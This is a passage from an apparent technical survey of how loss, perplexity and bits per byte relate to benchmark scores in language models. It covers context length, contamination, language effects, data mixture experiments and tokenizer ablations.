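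The loss on Pile-CC, the component taken from a general web crawl, tracked scores best on most tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation for a short passage, the correlation between lower loss and higher score was close to 1. Liu and colleagues had expected the loss on Wikipedia to track scores best, since Wikipedia has a reputation for quality and many benchmarks draw on it. They suggest that web text works well because it covers so many topics. The benchmarks included no programming or advanced mathematics, though, so the result is little evidence of which text would track those abilities.

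Magnusson and colleagues had made a similar comparison with six models. Models with lower perplexity on C4 tended to do better on HellaSwag, with a rank correlation of −0.77. On RedPajama's text the correlation was +0.94, so models that predicted that text better tended to do worse on HellaSwag. Perplexity on any single source did not track performance on all eight tasks. Six models are too few for firm conclusions, and their ranking on a given task often changed from one checkpoint to the next.

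Later work supports part of RegMix's result. *Domain2Vec* (2025) uses loss on Pile-CC as its target for choosing a mixture, and includes a model trained only on Pile-CC to check that this loss tracks benchmark scores. That check cannot show whether loss on other text would be a better guide. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) reports that, across language mixtures, lower loss in a language went with higher accuracy on tasks in that language, which supports measuring loss on text that resembles the task. The narrower claim that general web text is the best single guide still rests mainly on RegMix's 64 models and on tasks that suit web text.

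The Allen Institute for AI measured loss on the answers to benchmark questions when developing Olmo 3, an open model. The evaluation suite described in *Olmo 3* (2025) has 43 tasks covering science, medicine, mathematics, code and general knowledge. Small models do no better than chance on many of these tasks, so a change in the training data may not affect their scores at all. For small experiments, the institute therefore measured BPB on the correct or human-written answers. It trained sets of 30-million-parameter models on different data mixtures, predicted each task's BPB for untried mixtures, and looked for the mixture with the lowest average.

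The suite also includes a test on two collections of chatbot conversations that counts only the tokens that are difficult to learn, so that easy tokens don't dominate the result. Four benchmarks are not used during development, as a check against tuning the model to the suite. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) still uses the suite to report results, and *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to choose mixtures, likewise judges them by BPB on the answers to 52 tasks.

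An average over tasks is still a weighted average, so adding coding tasks would favour mixtures with more code. Some of Schaeffer and Koyejo's objections to BPB on benchmark answers also apply here, although comparing small models that share a tokenizer avoids the largest one.

### Context, document boundaries and sample size

Two evaluators can use the same text and still get different losses from the same model. One reason is how much preceding text the model sees. In the *LLMZip* experiments, the researchers limited LLaMA to different numbers of preceding tokens on the same million tokens of text8:

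| Preceding tokens | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| 31 | 0.914 |
| 127 | 0.751 |
| 255 | 0.724 |

Extending the context from 31 to 255 tokens lowered the loss by 21%. Most of that reduction had occurred by 127 tokens, so the choice between two long context limits would matter less than the choice between two short ones.

An evaluator must divide any document longer than the model's limit, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes two ways to do so. The evaluator can cut the text into separate chunks, as the *Holistic Evaluation* procedure does, or slide a window along it so that the model's input includes some earlier text. Suppose a document has 4,096 tokens and the model's limit is 2,048. With separate chunks, the model must predict token 2,049 without any context. If the window instead moves forward 1,024 tokens at a time and only the new tokens count toward the loss, every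 token after the first 1,024 has at least 1,024 tokens of context. The sliding window usually gives a lower loss, but the evaluator must run the model three times instead of two. Magnusson and colleagues use separate chunks because they require less compute.

To fill the model's input, an evaluator may join several short documents, as developers usually do in training. If the documents come from the same source, the earlier ones can help the model predict the later ones. The Paloma benchmark keeps documents separate, which is closer to how people normally use a model, but then document length affects the loss. Paloma includes posts from Gab and 4chan, two online forums known for hate speech. Perplexity was higher on the short Gab posts than on the long 4chan threads. Magnusson and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to context length and think it has little to do with how well the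 models fit each kind of toxic language.

The size of the sample matters too. Magnusson and colleagues drew 20 random samples from C4 at each of several sizes and measured one model's perplexity on them. The results varied less as the samples grew and as the model received more training. They settled on a target of a million tokens per source and 100,000 per domain, though they acknowledge that C4 may not be typical. A sample of 100,000 tokens may contain only a few dozen books. This variation affects comparisons between figures from different samples, and giving every model the same sample removes much of it.

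### Evaluation text in the training data

A model predicts text unusually well if it has seen that text in training. Suppose a model would score 0.76 BPB on a validation set it had never seen, but 5% of the set was in its training data and it memorised that part well enough to score 0.05 there. Its overall BPB is then 0.95 × 0.76 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.725. This is nearly 5% lower, a bigger difference than the gap between models A and B in the earlier example, even though the model is no better at predicting new text.

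Holding documents out of training doesn't fully prevent this, because web pages copy and quote one another. Magnusson and colleagues cite earlier work in which near-duplicates in the training data lowered perplexity on the affected documents by several points. For Paloma, they searched the training corpora for exact copies of evaluation paragraphs, ignoring very short ones, and removed every training document that contained a match. This removed 0.002% of the documents in mC4 and 2.75% in the Pile.

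The method misses paragraphs with small changes. It also doesn't work for code, whose lines Magnusson and colleagues describe as "short and often repeated", so they left the code unchecked. A low loss on public code could therefore reflect a genuine ability to predict code, repetition in the text, or copies in the training data.

### Different languages

Bytes are not a neutral unit across languages. In UTF-8, a Russian letter takes two bytes and a common Chinese character takes three. Suppose a model needs 6 bits to encode the word for "cat" in each of three languages:

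| Word | Characters | Bytes | Bits per character | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (English) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| кот (Russian) | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 猫 (Chinese) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The model predicts all three words equally well, but its BPB is twice as high for English as for Russian. Its bits per character are equal for English and Russian, but three times as high for Chinese. A validation set with more Russian text could therefore have a lower BPB without being any easier to predict.

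Researchers often try to avoid such problems by using parallel texts, which are translations of the same material. In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) tested how well this works. They trained small models on United Nations proceedings in six languages and European Parliament proceedings in 21, and compared six metrics: loss per token, perplexity, bits per character, two measures that compare a translation with its English version, and a score based on how highly the model ranks the correct token.

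Which languages looked hard depended on the metric. For the models trained on United Nations text, Chinese looked unusually hard in bits per character because it uses so few characters. Dividing the loss by the length of the English version instead reduced that gap, but French then looked unusually hard because its translations were long, even though French had a lower loss per token than English.

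Poelman and de Lhoneux also compared about 2,000 English news sentences with four human translations of each into German. If the metrics measured meaning, the choice of translation should not matter. But in 47% to 52% of cases, depending on the metric and model, the English sentence scored better than some of the German versions and worse than others, so which language looked easier depended on the translation used.

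With separate models for the two languages, the average loss per token was 6.91 for English and between 6.43 and 6.64 for the four original sets of German translations, so German looked easier in all four comparisons. The researchers then regrouped the German sentences so that one set held the easiest version of each and another held the hardest. The averages for the regrouped sets ranged from 5.89 to 7.23, so German could look either easier or harder than English. Ordinary test sets are not this lopsided, so the regrouping shows how much the choice of wording can change the average loss in an extreme case.

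These problems are less serious when comparing two models on the same text, because the number of bytes is the same for both models, whatever the language.

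## Experiments that change the training data

If two models share a tokenizer and are tested on the same text, their losses are in the same units, but comparing them can still mislead if the models were trained on different data. To isolate the effect of the data, several groups have trained sets of models from scratch with the same tokenizer and recipe, changing only the corpus or the proportions of its sources.

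### One loss, three error rates

Gadre and colleagues trained their 104 models on three corpora: the web crawls C4 and RefinedWeb, and the more varied RedPajama. For each model they measured the loss on held-out C4 text and the average error on 17 benchmark tasks, meaning the share of questions the model got wrong. They then fitted a separate curve for each corpus:

Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL)

L is the loss in nats per token, and ε is the error that the curve approaches at very high loss. The second term is the improvement over that level, which grows as the loss falls. The constants k and γ set its size and how quickly it grows. Since exp(L) is the perplexity, the law can also be written as ε − k / perplexity^γ.

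The table gives the fitted constants for each corpus and the errors they predict at three values of the C4 loss.

| Training corpus | ε | k | γ | Error at L = 3.5 | Error at L = 3.0 | Error at L = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.850 | 2.08 | 0.756 | 70.2% | 63.5% | 53.6% |
| RedPajama | 0.857 | 2.21 | 0.715 | 67.6% | 59.8% | 48.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.865 | 2.21 | 0.707 | 67.9% | 60.0% | 48.8% |

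For a model trained on C4, a loss of 3.0 gives a predicted error rate of 0.850 − 2.08 × exp(−2.268), or 0.635. A model trained on RedPajama with the same loss on the same text would get nearly four percentage points fewer questions wrong. To match it, the C4 model would have to lower its loss to about 2.79. According to the scaling law Gadre and colleagues fitted for C4, that would take about 3.4 times as much training compute, at 20 tokens per parameter.

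The C4 models have an advantage in loss because the evaluation text comes from the same source as their training data. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens, the fitted laws predict a C4 loss of 2.29 after training on C4, 2.42 after RefinedWeb and 2.46 after RedPajama. Yet the predicted errors for all three are between 46% and 48%, and the C4 model's is no lower than the others'. Gadre and colleagues warn that comparing models trained on different data "with a single loss evaluation can be misleading", and recommend fitting the error curve separately for each corpus.

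Each curve was fitted to only six models, so the small difference between RedPajama and RefinedWeb means little. The gap between C4 and RedPajama is more trustworthy, because the laws for those two corpora predicted the average error of the 6.9-billion-parameter models to within 0.2% of its value. But for the model trained on C4, the predicted error on HellaSwag alone differed from the true value by 80%, so the gap between the average curves may not hold on individual tasks.

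### Converting a loss from one corpus to another

The curves differ, but each is smooth, so it might be possible to convert a loss on one corpus into a loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) looked for a conversion rule in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*. They trained 528 models, 88 on each of six corpora, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. FineWeb is general web text, and FineWeb-Edu is the part of it that a classifier rated as educational. SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus mix several sources, Proof-Pile-2 is mathematical, and StarCoder is computer code.

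The researchers paired models of the same size that had trained on the same number of tokens but on different corpora. The losses of each pair closely followed a shifted power law:

L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is the loss of the model trained and tested on the first corpus, and L₁ is the loss of the paired model trained and tested on the second. E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses from each corpus's own scaling law, so L₀ − E₀ is the first model's reducible loss. K scales that reducible loss, and the exponent κ determines how the relation curves, with κ = 1 giving a straight line.

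Suppose the irreducible loss is 2.0 for a web corpus and 0.8 for a code corpus, with K = 0.6 and κ = 1. (These values are invented.) A model with a loss of 3.0 on web text corresponds to one with a loss of 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.4 on code. If more training lowers the web loss to 2.5, the corresponding code loss is 1.1. In each pair, the code model has a much lower loss, even though both models are the same size and were trained on the same amount of text.

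Across the real corpora, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72, so the same increase in scale could reduce the loss much more on one corpus than on another. The curves also predicted the losses of 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with about 20 times as much compute as any model used in the fit.

A researcher with a scaling law for one corpus can use this relation to derive a law for another after training as few as eight models on the new corpus. The relation also implies that the best model size for a given compute budget is the same for both corpora, because L₁ rises and falls with L₀. This agrees with the Chinchilla study's finding that the best division of compute between parameters and tokens hardly changed from one corpus to another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say that the best size is roughly the same across their six corpora but may differ for others.

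They fitted the same kind of curve to a single model's losses on two texts, its own training corpus and some other text. The curve's last term is then the lowest loss that training on the first text could reach on the second, even with unlimited parameters and data. This limit was often well above the loss models reached by training on the second text directly, even for mixtures as similar as SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus.

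The curve from FineWeb to StarCoder has κ greater than 1, so improvements on web text bring diminishing returns on code. With κ = 2, for example, cutting the reducible web loss from 1.0 to 0.5 would lower the code loss by 0.75K, but cutting it again to 0.25 would lower the code loss by only 0.19K. For the loss on answers to benchmark questions, κ was often below 1, so later reductions in training loss brought larger gains than earlier ones of the same size.

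An outsider can't use these results to convert one developer's reported loss into another's, because the constants come from many models trained on both corpora. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also note that the translation would no longer hold if the architecture or training algorithm changed.

### Changing one thing at a time

Models from different developers usually differ in many ways besides their training data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of several of these differences using over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

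The researchers plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Both losses fall as a model trains, and the points form a loss-to-loss curve. The researchers then changed one setting, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new points fell on the old curve. If they do, the change may make training faster or slower, but a given loss on general text still corresponds to the same loss on the benchmark answers. The table lists the settings they tried and, for each kind of change, the area between the curves fitted before and after it, with losses in BPB.

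| What changed | Settings in their own models | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, the Pile without copyrighted material | 0.22 |
| Architecture | Llama, Mamba | 0.02 |
| Model size | 59 to 420 million parameters | 0.02 |
| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 or 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Optimization | two learning rates, two schedules, two weight decays | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | vocabulary of 50,257 or about 128,000 | 0.01 |

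Changing the training data moved the curve by about 0.11 bits per byte (BPB) on average, based on the area measured over losses from 0 to 2 BPB. No other change moved it by more than about 0.01 BPB.

Llama and Mamba models trained on the same data had nearly identical curves, even though the two architectures work very differently. Llama is a transformer, which uses all the earlier tokens in its input directly when predicting the next one, while Mamba is a state-space model, which carries forward a compressed summary of them. Changing the width, the number of layers or the optimization settings (which control how training adjusts the parameters) also made little difference. The researchers tried a second optimizer too, but most of those runs failed to converge, so they left them out.

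The data comparison also included released models trained on the Pile and on a deduplicated version of it. Removing the duplicates alone moved the curve slightly. Changing the corpus still had a large effect when the horizontal axis showed loss on C4 instead of FineWeb-Edu, so the effect did not depend on measuring loss on text from one model's own training corpus.

The 1.7-billion-parameter models that the creators of FineWeb trained and released to compare several corpora did not fit this pattern. In the tokenizer comparison, they were clearly off the curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' own models, despite having the same training data and architecture. The researchers suggest that the cause may be weight tying, where a model uses one set of numbers both to represent the tokens it reads and to score the tokens it might predict. They did not test this, so some difference other than data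 may matter more than the table indicates.

Their own models were also small. The largest had 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. At that size, the Mamba model never beat guessing on the harder of two sets of school science questions. They added released models with up to 20 billion parameters, but almost all of the larger ones had trained on the Pile, so the comparison between corpora comes mostly from small models. They also lacked the compute to train every combination of settings. The study is strong evidence that data matter more than the other factors at small scale, but weaker evidence that the other factors remain unimportant in models thousands of times larger.

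### When general loss and benchmark scores disagree

The results for individual texts show what moving the curve means in practice. They come from Mamba models with 421 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training. Every loss column except the first gives the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, and PIQA tests everyday physical common sense.

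| Training corpus | C4 text | ARC-Easy | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.17 | 6.34 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 3.73 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.66 | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.94 |

On held-out C4 text, the model trained on C4 has a loss about half a nat lower than the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, probably because the text comes from its own corpus. On text from RefinedWeb, another web crawl, its loss is slightly higher, at 3.85 against 3.77. The C4 model does slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, but much worse on the science questions and the exam questions of MMLU. FineWeb-Edu has less of the advertising, chat and shopping text found in an ordinary crawl and more text that resembles a textbook, so training on it instead of C4 raised the loss on C4 text and lowered it on exam answers.

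A lower loss on an answer doesn't always mean a higher score. Models this small usually do little better than chance on MMLU, and some of the gap there may come from how readily each model produces an answer in the expected form, which is the format term in Schaeffer and Koyejo's analysis. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues at Google (2025) include actual scores in their results in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*. They trained models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from SlimPajama, changing only the proportions of its seven sources. They chose some of the mixtures themselves and took others from earlier work.

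For each model, they measured the average score on ten benchmarks and the average loss on held-out text from the seven sources, weighting the sources equally. They report the average loss as perplexity.

| How the mixture was chosen | Average perplexity | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| To minimize loss on the seven sources | 8.04 | 35.2 |
| In proportion to the size of each source | 8.45 | 37.0 |
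| To minimize both kinds of loss together | 9.26 | 38.3 |
| To minimize loss on question-answering text | 10.44 | 38.2 |

The mixture with the lowest perplexity on general text had the lowest score, and the mixture with the highest perplexity scored three points higher. Their losses differ by 0.26 nats per token, more than the gap between the C4 and RedPajama models at equal compute in Gadre and colleagues' scaling laws. Ranking the four models by general loss would have put them in almost exactly the reverse order of their scores, even though they had the same tokenizer, architecture, size and amount of training.

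Belenki and colleagues chose the last two mixtures using loss on questions and answers from four benchmarks. This gave those mixtures some advantage, because the ten benchmarks used for scoring test similar abilities. They kept the two sets of benchmarks separate, however, so the models were not simply tuned to the final tests. The sources that help with question answering were evidently not the ones that lower average loss over papers, code, books and web pages.

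In a separate analysis of models with 510 million parameters, the researchers used rank correlation to measure how consistently models with lower loss on each kind of text had higher scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models from lowest to highest loss also ranked them from highest to lowest score.

| Evaluation text | Rank correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers from other benchmarks | 0.84 |
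| C4 | 0.77 |
| Common Crawl web text | 0.74 |
| Books | 0.57 |
| Average over the seven sources | 0.28 |
| Wikipedia | 0.05 |
| Academic papers from arXiv | −0.23 |
| Code from GitHub | −0.34 |

As in RegMix, loss on general web text was a much better guide to benchmark scores than loss on Wikipedia. Models that predicted code better tended to score lower, probably because none of the ten benchmarks tests programming and training on more code means training on less of everything else.

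### Code, mathematics and translation

Training on programming and mathematical text clearly helps on tests that do include those subjects. In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) compared 15 ways of mixing the sources of Dolma, an open corpus of about 2 trillion tokens. They trained models with the same tokenizer and architecture on every mixture, at six levels of compute. The largest models had 4.1 billion parameters and used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP each.

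The researchers doubted that loss on pretraining text would reflect usefulness, so they measured loss on the correct answers to benchmark tasks. Three of the mixtures show the range of results at the largest scale. MATH contains competition math problems, MBPP contains short Python exercises, and FLoRes contains sentences to translate.

| Mixture | MATH | MBPP | FLoRes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax Ablation | 0.92 | 0.84 | 2.86 |
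| UniMax | 1.01 | 0.95 | 2.07 |
| DoReMi Uniform | 1.39 | 1.17 | 1.73 |

Softmax Ablation gives more weight to sources that seem useful for the benchmark tasks. Of all 15 mixtures, it had the lowest loss on mathematics and code and the highest on translation. DoReMi Uniform, which weights each source by how much a small model can still improve on it, was the best at translation and among the worst at mathematics. UniMax, which spreads training as evenly as possible over the sources while limiting repetition, came between them on all three tasks.

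These differences are large compared with the effect of scale. With 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fiftieth of the largest budget, the Softmax Ablation mixture had a loss of 1.21 on MATH and 1.09 on MBPP, both lower than DoReMi Uniform reached with the full budget. In translation, DoReMi Uniform did better, beating Softmax Ablation's best result with a tenth of the compute. A single loss figure for each model would hide the fact that each is better in different domains.

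(The paper's average ranks match these losses only if one of its tables has switched the labels of two similar mixtures. The figures for Softmax Ablation may therefore belong to a version that estimates usefulness by asking a language model to rate sample documents, instead of by training a small model on each source. The comparison of losses is the same either way.)

The amount of distinct text in each source matters as well as its share of the mixture. Specialised corpora tend to be small, so a long training run that relies heavily on them repeats them many times. Held and colleagues imitated a run of 1.6 trillion tokens by shrinking every source in proportion, to about a fifteenth of its size for the largest models. With the smaller sources, Softmax Ablation's loss on MATH rose from 0.92 to 1.54, compared with 1.13 for UtiliMax, a method that balances usefulness against variety. Two developers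 could therefore report the same data mixture and get different results if they have different amounts of distinct text in each category.

Leaving code out of the training data can also make a model's loss on code hard to predict. Gadre and colleagues tested models trained on C4, whose filters remove most code, on text in 100 programming languages. Scaling laws fitted to small models often predicted the larger models' loss badly. The same approach worked much better for German, even though C4 is filtered to be English. The general form of a scaling law therefore can't be relied on to predict loss on kinds of text that the training data barely cover.

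### Why the mixture has such a large effect

The more often a kind of text appears in training, the more it influences the model's parameters. If a developer raises the share of code in a 100-billion-token run from 5% to 40%, the model trains on 35 billion more tokens of code and 35 billion fewer of everything else. The model also has a limited number of parameters, so getting better at predicting variable names and indentation can make it worse at predicting facts about history or chemistry.

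With unlimited parameters and data, this competition would mostly disappear. Belenki and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor for a mixture is a weighted average of the best predictors for its separate sources, with weights that depend on the preceding text. The weight of each source is proportional to

(share of the source in the mixture) × (probability of the preceding text in that source).

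Suppose a corpus is 10% code and 90% web text, and a passage begins with a phrase that is 50 times as common in code. The code predictor's weight is then (0.1 × 50) / (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1), or 85%. Raising the share of code to 40% would increase this weight only to 97%. Since a longer passage usually makes its source even clearer, an ideal model would predict code almost as well with either mixture. The large effects in the experiments therefore probably come mainly from limits on real models' size and training.

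Belenki and colleagues found partial support for this theory in a practical test. They trained seven small models, one on each source, and averaged their predictions, weighting each model by its source's share of a proposed mixture. The average was good at ranking untried mixtures by their loss on the seven sources, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but it predicted the loss itself less accurately than a guess that every mixture would have the same average loss. One likely reason is that the weights were fixed, whereas the theorem lets them change with the context.

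The training mixture changes what a model is good at, but a general loss can miss the change because it also counts text that has little to do with the tasks. In Belenki and colleagues' experiments, one mixture took equal amounts from all seven sources, and another sampled them in proportion to their size, which made it mostly web text. Compared with the equal mixture, the size-based mixture lowered the loss on C4 and Common Crawl by 0.11 and 0.14 nats but raised it on the other five sources by 0.03 to 0.18 nats. Its average loss across the seven sources, weighted equally, was 0.04 nats higher, yet its benchmark score was also higher, at 37.0 against 35.9.

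If the two web sources together had made up 80% of the evaluation text, with the other five sharing the rest equally, the model trained on the size-based mixture would have had the lower average loss, by about 0.08 nats. The losses would then have ranked the models in the same order as the scores on these ten benchmarks. But a developer who wanted a coding assistant and relied on that average would probably have chosen the wrong model, since the one trained on the equal mixture was clearly better at predicting code.

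## Experiments that change only the tokenizer

In the data experiments, the tokenizer stayed the same. Several groups have instead trained the same architecture on the same text with different tokenizers. If bits per byte (BPB) is a fair comparison across tokenizers, the models with lower BPB in these experiments should generally do better at tasks.

### What else changes with the tokenizer

Changing a model's tokenizer always changes something else too. Longer tokens turn a text into a shorter sequence, so the model does less arithmetic per byte and fits more text into its context. A larger vocabulary also adds parameters, because the model stores a set of numbers for every token. Researchers therefore have to choose which of these to hold equal.

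In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained every model in a set on the same text in the same order, with the same layers and optimizer settings. By Schaeffer and Koyejo's count, the models Meister released have between 0.98 and 1.60 billion parameters and were trained on between 9.0 and 10.5 billion tokens. Meister describes the differences in token count and in text per context window as part of the effect under study on the release page, *Tokenizer ablations*.

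TokSuite, which Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues released in 2026, instead holds the number of training tokens equal. It has a model of about a billion parameters for each of 14 existing tokenizers, from one that uses single bytes to one with a vocabulary of 256,000. Eight more models vary the random seed, the model size or the amount of text. The 14 main models each trained on 100 billion tokens, which is 100 gigabytes of text for the byte model but about 400 gigabytes for a model whose tokens average four bytes. A difference in BPB between those two could come from the tokenizer or from the extra text.

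### Tokenizer statistics, BPB and scores

Meister built 44 tokenizers, nearly all with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. They differed in the text used to build the vocabulary, the algorithm that builds it, and the rule that first splits text into words, numbers and punctuation. Meister trained a 1.27-billion-parameter model with each of these tokenizers, and with those of Llama 3 and Mistral-Nemo, on a mixture of English, 30 other languages, mathematics and code. Models of this size learned little programming from that mixture, so Meister also trained a second set of models, with 22 of the tokenizers, on 20 billion tokens of mathematics and code.

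The study tested whether quick-to-compute statistics of a tokenizer's output could replace some of these training runs. The table gives rank correlations for four of the 14 statistics, across 29 tokenizers (19 for the two code columns). BLiMP tests grammar by checking whether the model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability. Asterisks mark correlations that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

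| Tokenizer statistic | BPB, 31 languages | BPB, code | MBPP score | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How evenly the text uses the vocabulary | −0.80* | −0.49 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Amount of text per token | −0.51* | −0.12 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Splits numbers at the thousands | −0.41 | −0.62* | 0.21 | −0.51* |
| Token boundaries match the grammar of code | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.61* | 0.10 |

The first two statistics, which concern how efficiently a tokenizer encodes text, correlate with BPB across languages but not with either of the scores. The only statistic that correlates with the programming score, MBPP, has almost no relation to BPB. Splitting numbers at the thousands is associated with better BPB on code but worse grammar scores.

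Removing a single tokenizer from the comparison makes both correlations with scores lose significance. Meister thinks the MBPP result comes from how the tokenizers handle line breaks, and the BLiMP result from a difference between two algorithms that has nothing to do with numbers. Two later studies reach slightly different conclusions. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) covers three sets of models and nine languages and finds no statistic that reliably predicts task performance. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that, within a language, eight of nine statistics are related to both BPB and scores on a multilingual version of BLiMP.

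The difference between algorithms is a clear case of BPB and a score disagreeing. The unigram algorithm starts with a large vocabulary and removes the entries that contribute least, whereas BPE builds up from single bytes. These three tokenizers share a splitting rule and the text used to build them:

| Algorithm | BPB on held-out text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | 0.713 | 82.0% |
| SuperBPE | 0.724 | 80.4% |
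| Unigram | 0.734 | 83.4% |

The unigram tokenizer has the worst BPB but the best grammar score. In Meister's main comparison, all five unigram tokenizers scored higher on BLiMP than every ordinary BPE tokenizer, although most of the BPE tokenizers had lower BPB.

Even the BPB ranking of the two algorithms may not hold in other experiments. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, Sander Land found in 2026 that unigram-family tokenizers had consistently lower BPB than BPE across 20 random seeds. Land's variant, MinGram, roughly tied with BPE in Meister's experiments. How researchers build a unigram tokenizer may therefore matter more than whether they choose unigram or BPE.

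### How closely BPB tracks scores

Schaeffer and Koyejo looked for a general relation between BPB and benchmark scores among the released models, using 85 tokenizers and averaging repeated runs. For each of four benchmarks, they measured each model's BPB on the benchmark's problems and reference answers (for BLiMP, on the grammatical sentences) and compared it with the model's score. HumanEval, like MBPP, consists of short programming exercises, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems. If lower BPB meant a better model, BPB and score would have a strong negative correlation.

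| Benchmark | Correlation of BPB with score | Spread of scores, relative to run-to-run noise | Strongest correlation the noise allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | +0.02 | 2.4 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | −0.22 | 1.2 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | −0.28 | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | −0.30 | 1.4 | 0.66 |

The 95% interval for BLiMP runs from −0.27 to +0.31. The interval for MBPP also includes zero, but those for HumanEval and GSM8K do not. Even on GSM8K, BPB accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

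The last two columns show how much of this weakness could be due to noise. Retraining a model with a different random seed changes its score, and Schaeffer and Koyejo estimated the size of this change from 17 configurations that Meister had trained twice. If scores vary k times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs, this noise alone limits any correlation with the score to √(1 − 1/k²). For MBPP, where k is 1.2, the limit is about 0.55, and allowing for noise in BPB as well lowers it to 0.51.

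Every correlation is less than half its limit, so noise does not fully explain why they are weak. Dividing each correlation by its limit gives a rough estimate of its value without noise, which is about −0.45 for GSM8K, −0.43 for MBPP, −0.36 for HumanEval and still almost zero for BLiMP. The underlying relation may therefore be moderate for the first three benchmarks.

Another weakness of the programming and mathematics results is that Schaeffer and Koyejo used the models trained on the general mixture, which can barely do these tasks. When Meister trained five such models for about twice as long, none solved more than 7% of the MBPP problems. Differences between scores this low are little evidence of how BPB would relate to scores in models that can program.

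The correlation between BPB and benchmark scores depends considerably on the text used to measure BPB. BPB on held-out text from the training mixture had a rank correlation of −0.65 with GSM8K scores (interval −0.78 to −0.47). That is about as strong as it could be given the noise, and it partly supports Limisiewicz. The same BPB correlated only weakly with HumanEval (−0.26), MBPP (−0.16) and BLiMP (+0.11). BPB on multilingual text had a correlation of +0.36 with MBPP, so tokenizers with worse BPB on that text tended to score higher on this programming benchmark.

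### The part of BPB that does not affect the answer

On multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and Koyejo could also calculate how much of a BPB difference came from the format term, which does not affect accuracy, and how much from the decision term, which reflects the choice among the options.

They computed both terms for 49 models, 33 from TokEval and 16 from TokSuite, on MMLU, ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. When the models predicted the full text of the answers and one tokenizer's BPB was 0.10 lower than another's, its decision term was typically only 0.003 to 0.046 lower, depending on the benchmark and the set of models. The rest of the difference was in the format term. They found the same pattern when the models predicted only the letter of the answer, but this is weak evidence because every model was guessing and the decision term had little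 room to change.

Separating the terms helped most on ARC-Easy. Across 24 TokEval tokenizers, accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.37 with the whole code length and −0.89 with the decision term alone. On MMLU, where models of this size do little better than chance, the two correlations were about equal, at −0.47 and −0.43.

BPB and the decision term moved together most closely on HellaSwag, probably because people wrote its correct endings and a language model generated the wrong ones. A model that is better at predicting human writing therefore gives the correct ending an advantage, whether or not the model follows the story. When Schaeffer and Koyejo showed the models only the endings, the models chose the right one 31% of the time, compared with 36% with the passage and 25% by guessing. Earlier studies found that loss on web text tracks HellaSwag scores especially well, and some of that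 agreement may have the same cause.

### SuperBPE and models that read bytes

Larger models show the same kind of disagreement. Alisa Liu, Jonathan Hayase and colleagues introduced SuperBPE in 2025 and released 8-billion-parameter models trained with equal compute, some using SuperBPE and others ordinary BPE. Schaeffer and Koyejo quote Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the rankings by BPB and by task performance "are not consistent".

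Liu, Hayase and colleagues suggest that the tokens scored in a task tend to be among the hardest to predict. In an invented example, a model's loss is 0.2 bits on each of 90 easy bytes and 4 bits on each of 10 hard ones, for a BPB of 0.58. One new tokenizer lowers the loss on each easy byte to 0.15 bits, which gives a BPB of 0.535. Another instead lowers the loss on each hard byte to 3.7 bits, which gives a BPB of 0.55. If the answers to test questions lie in the hard bytes, the model with the second tokenizer will do better on the test despite its higher BPB.

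Some models predict one byte at a time instead of using an ordinary tokenizer. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues compared such models with ordinary token models. All had roughly a billion parameters and were trained on at most a trillion bytes of text. Some learned by distillation, in which a model imitates another model's probabilities instead of learning only from the text. The researchers concluded that BPB cannot fairly compare models that differ in training objective and tokenization, and suggested that the cause may be how much compute each model spends per unit of data. Limisiewicz, a co-author of the paper, later defended BPB against Schaeffer and Koyejo. The two positions are compatible if BPB is informative among models that differ only in their tokenizers and less so when the training objective differs too.

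Wang and colleagues compared byte models with token models that had a vocabulary of 49,152. The byte models had lower BPB at equal parameter counts, but the token models did at equal training compute. A byte model processes about four times as many positions for the same text, so it uses more compute per parameter. The comparison does not completely isolate the tokenizer, because the byte models also used two extra training and design techniques.

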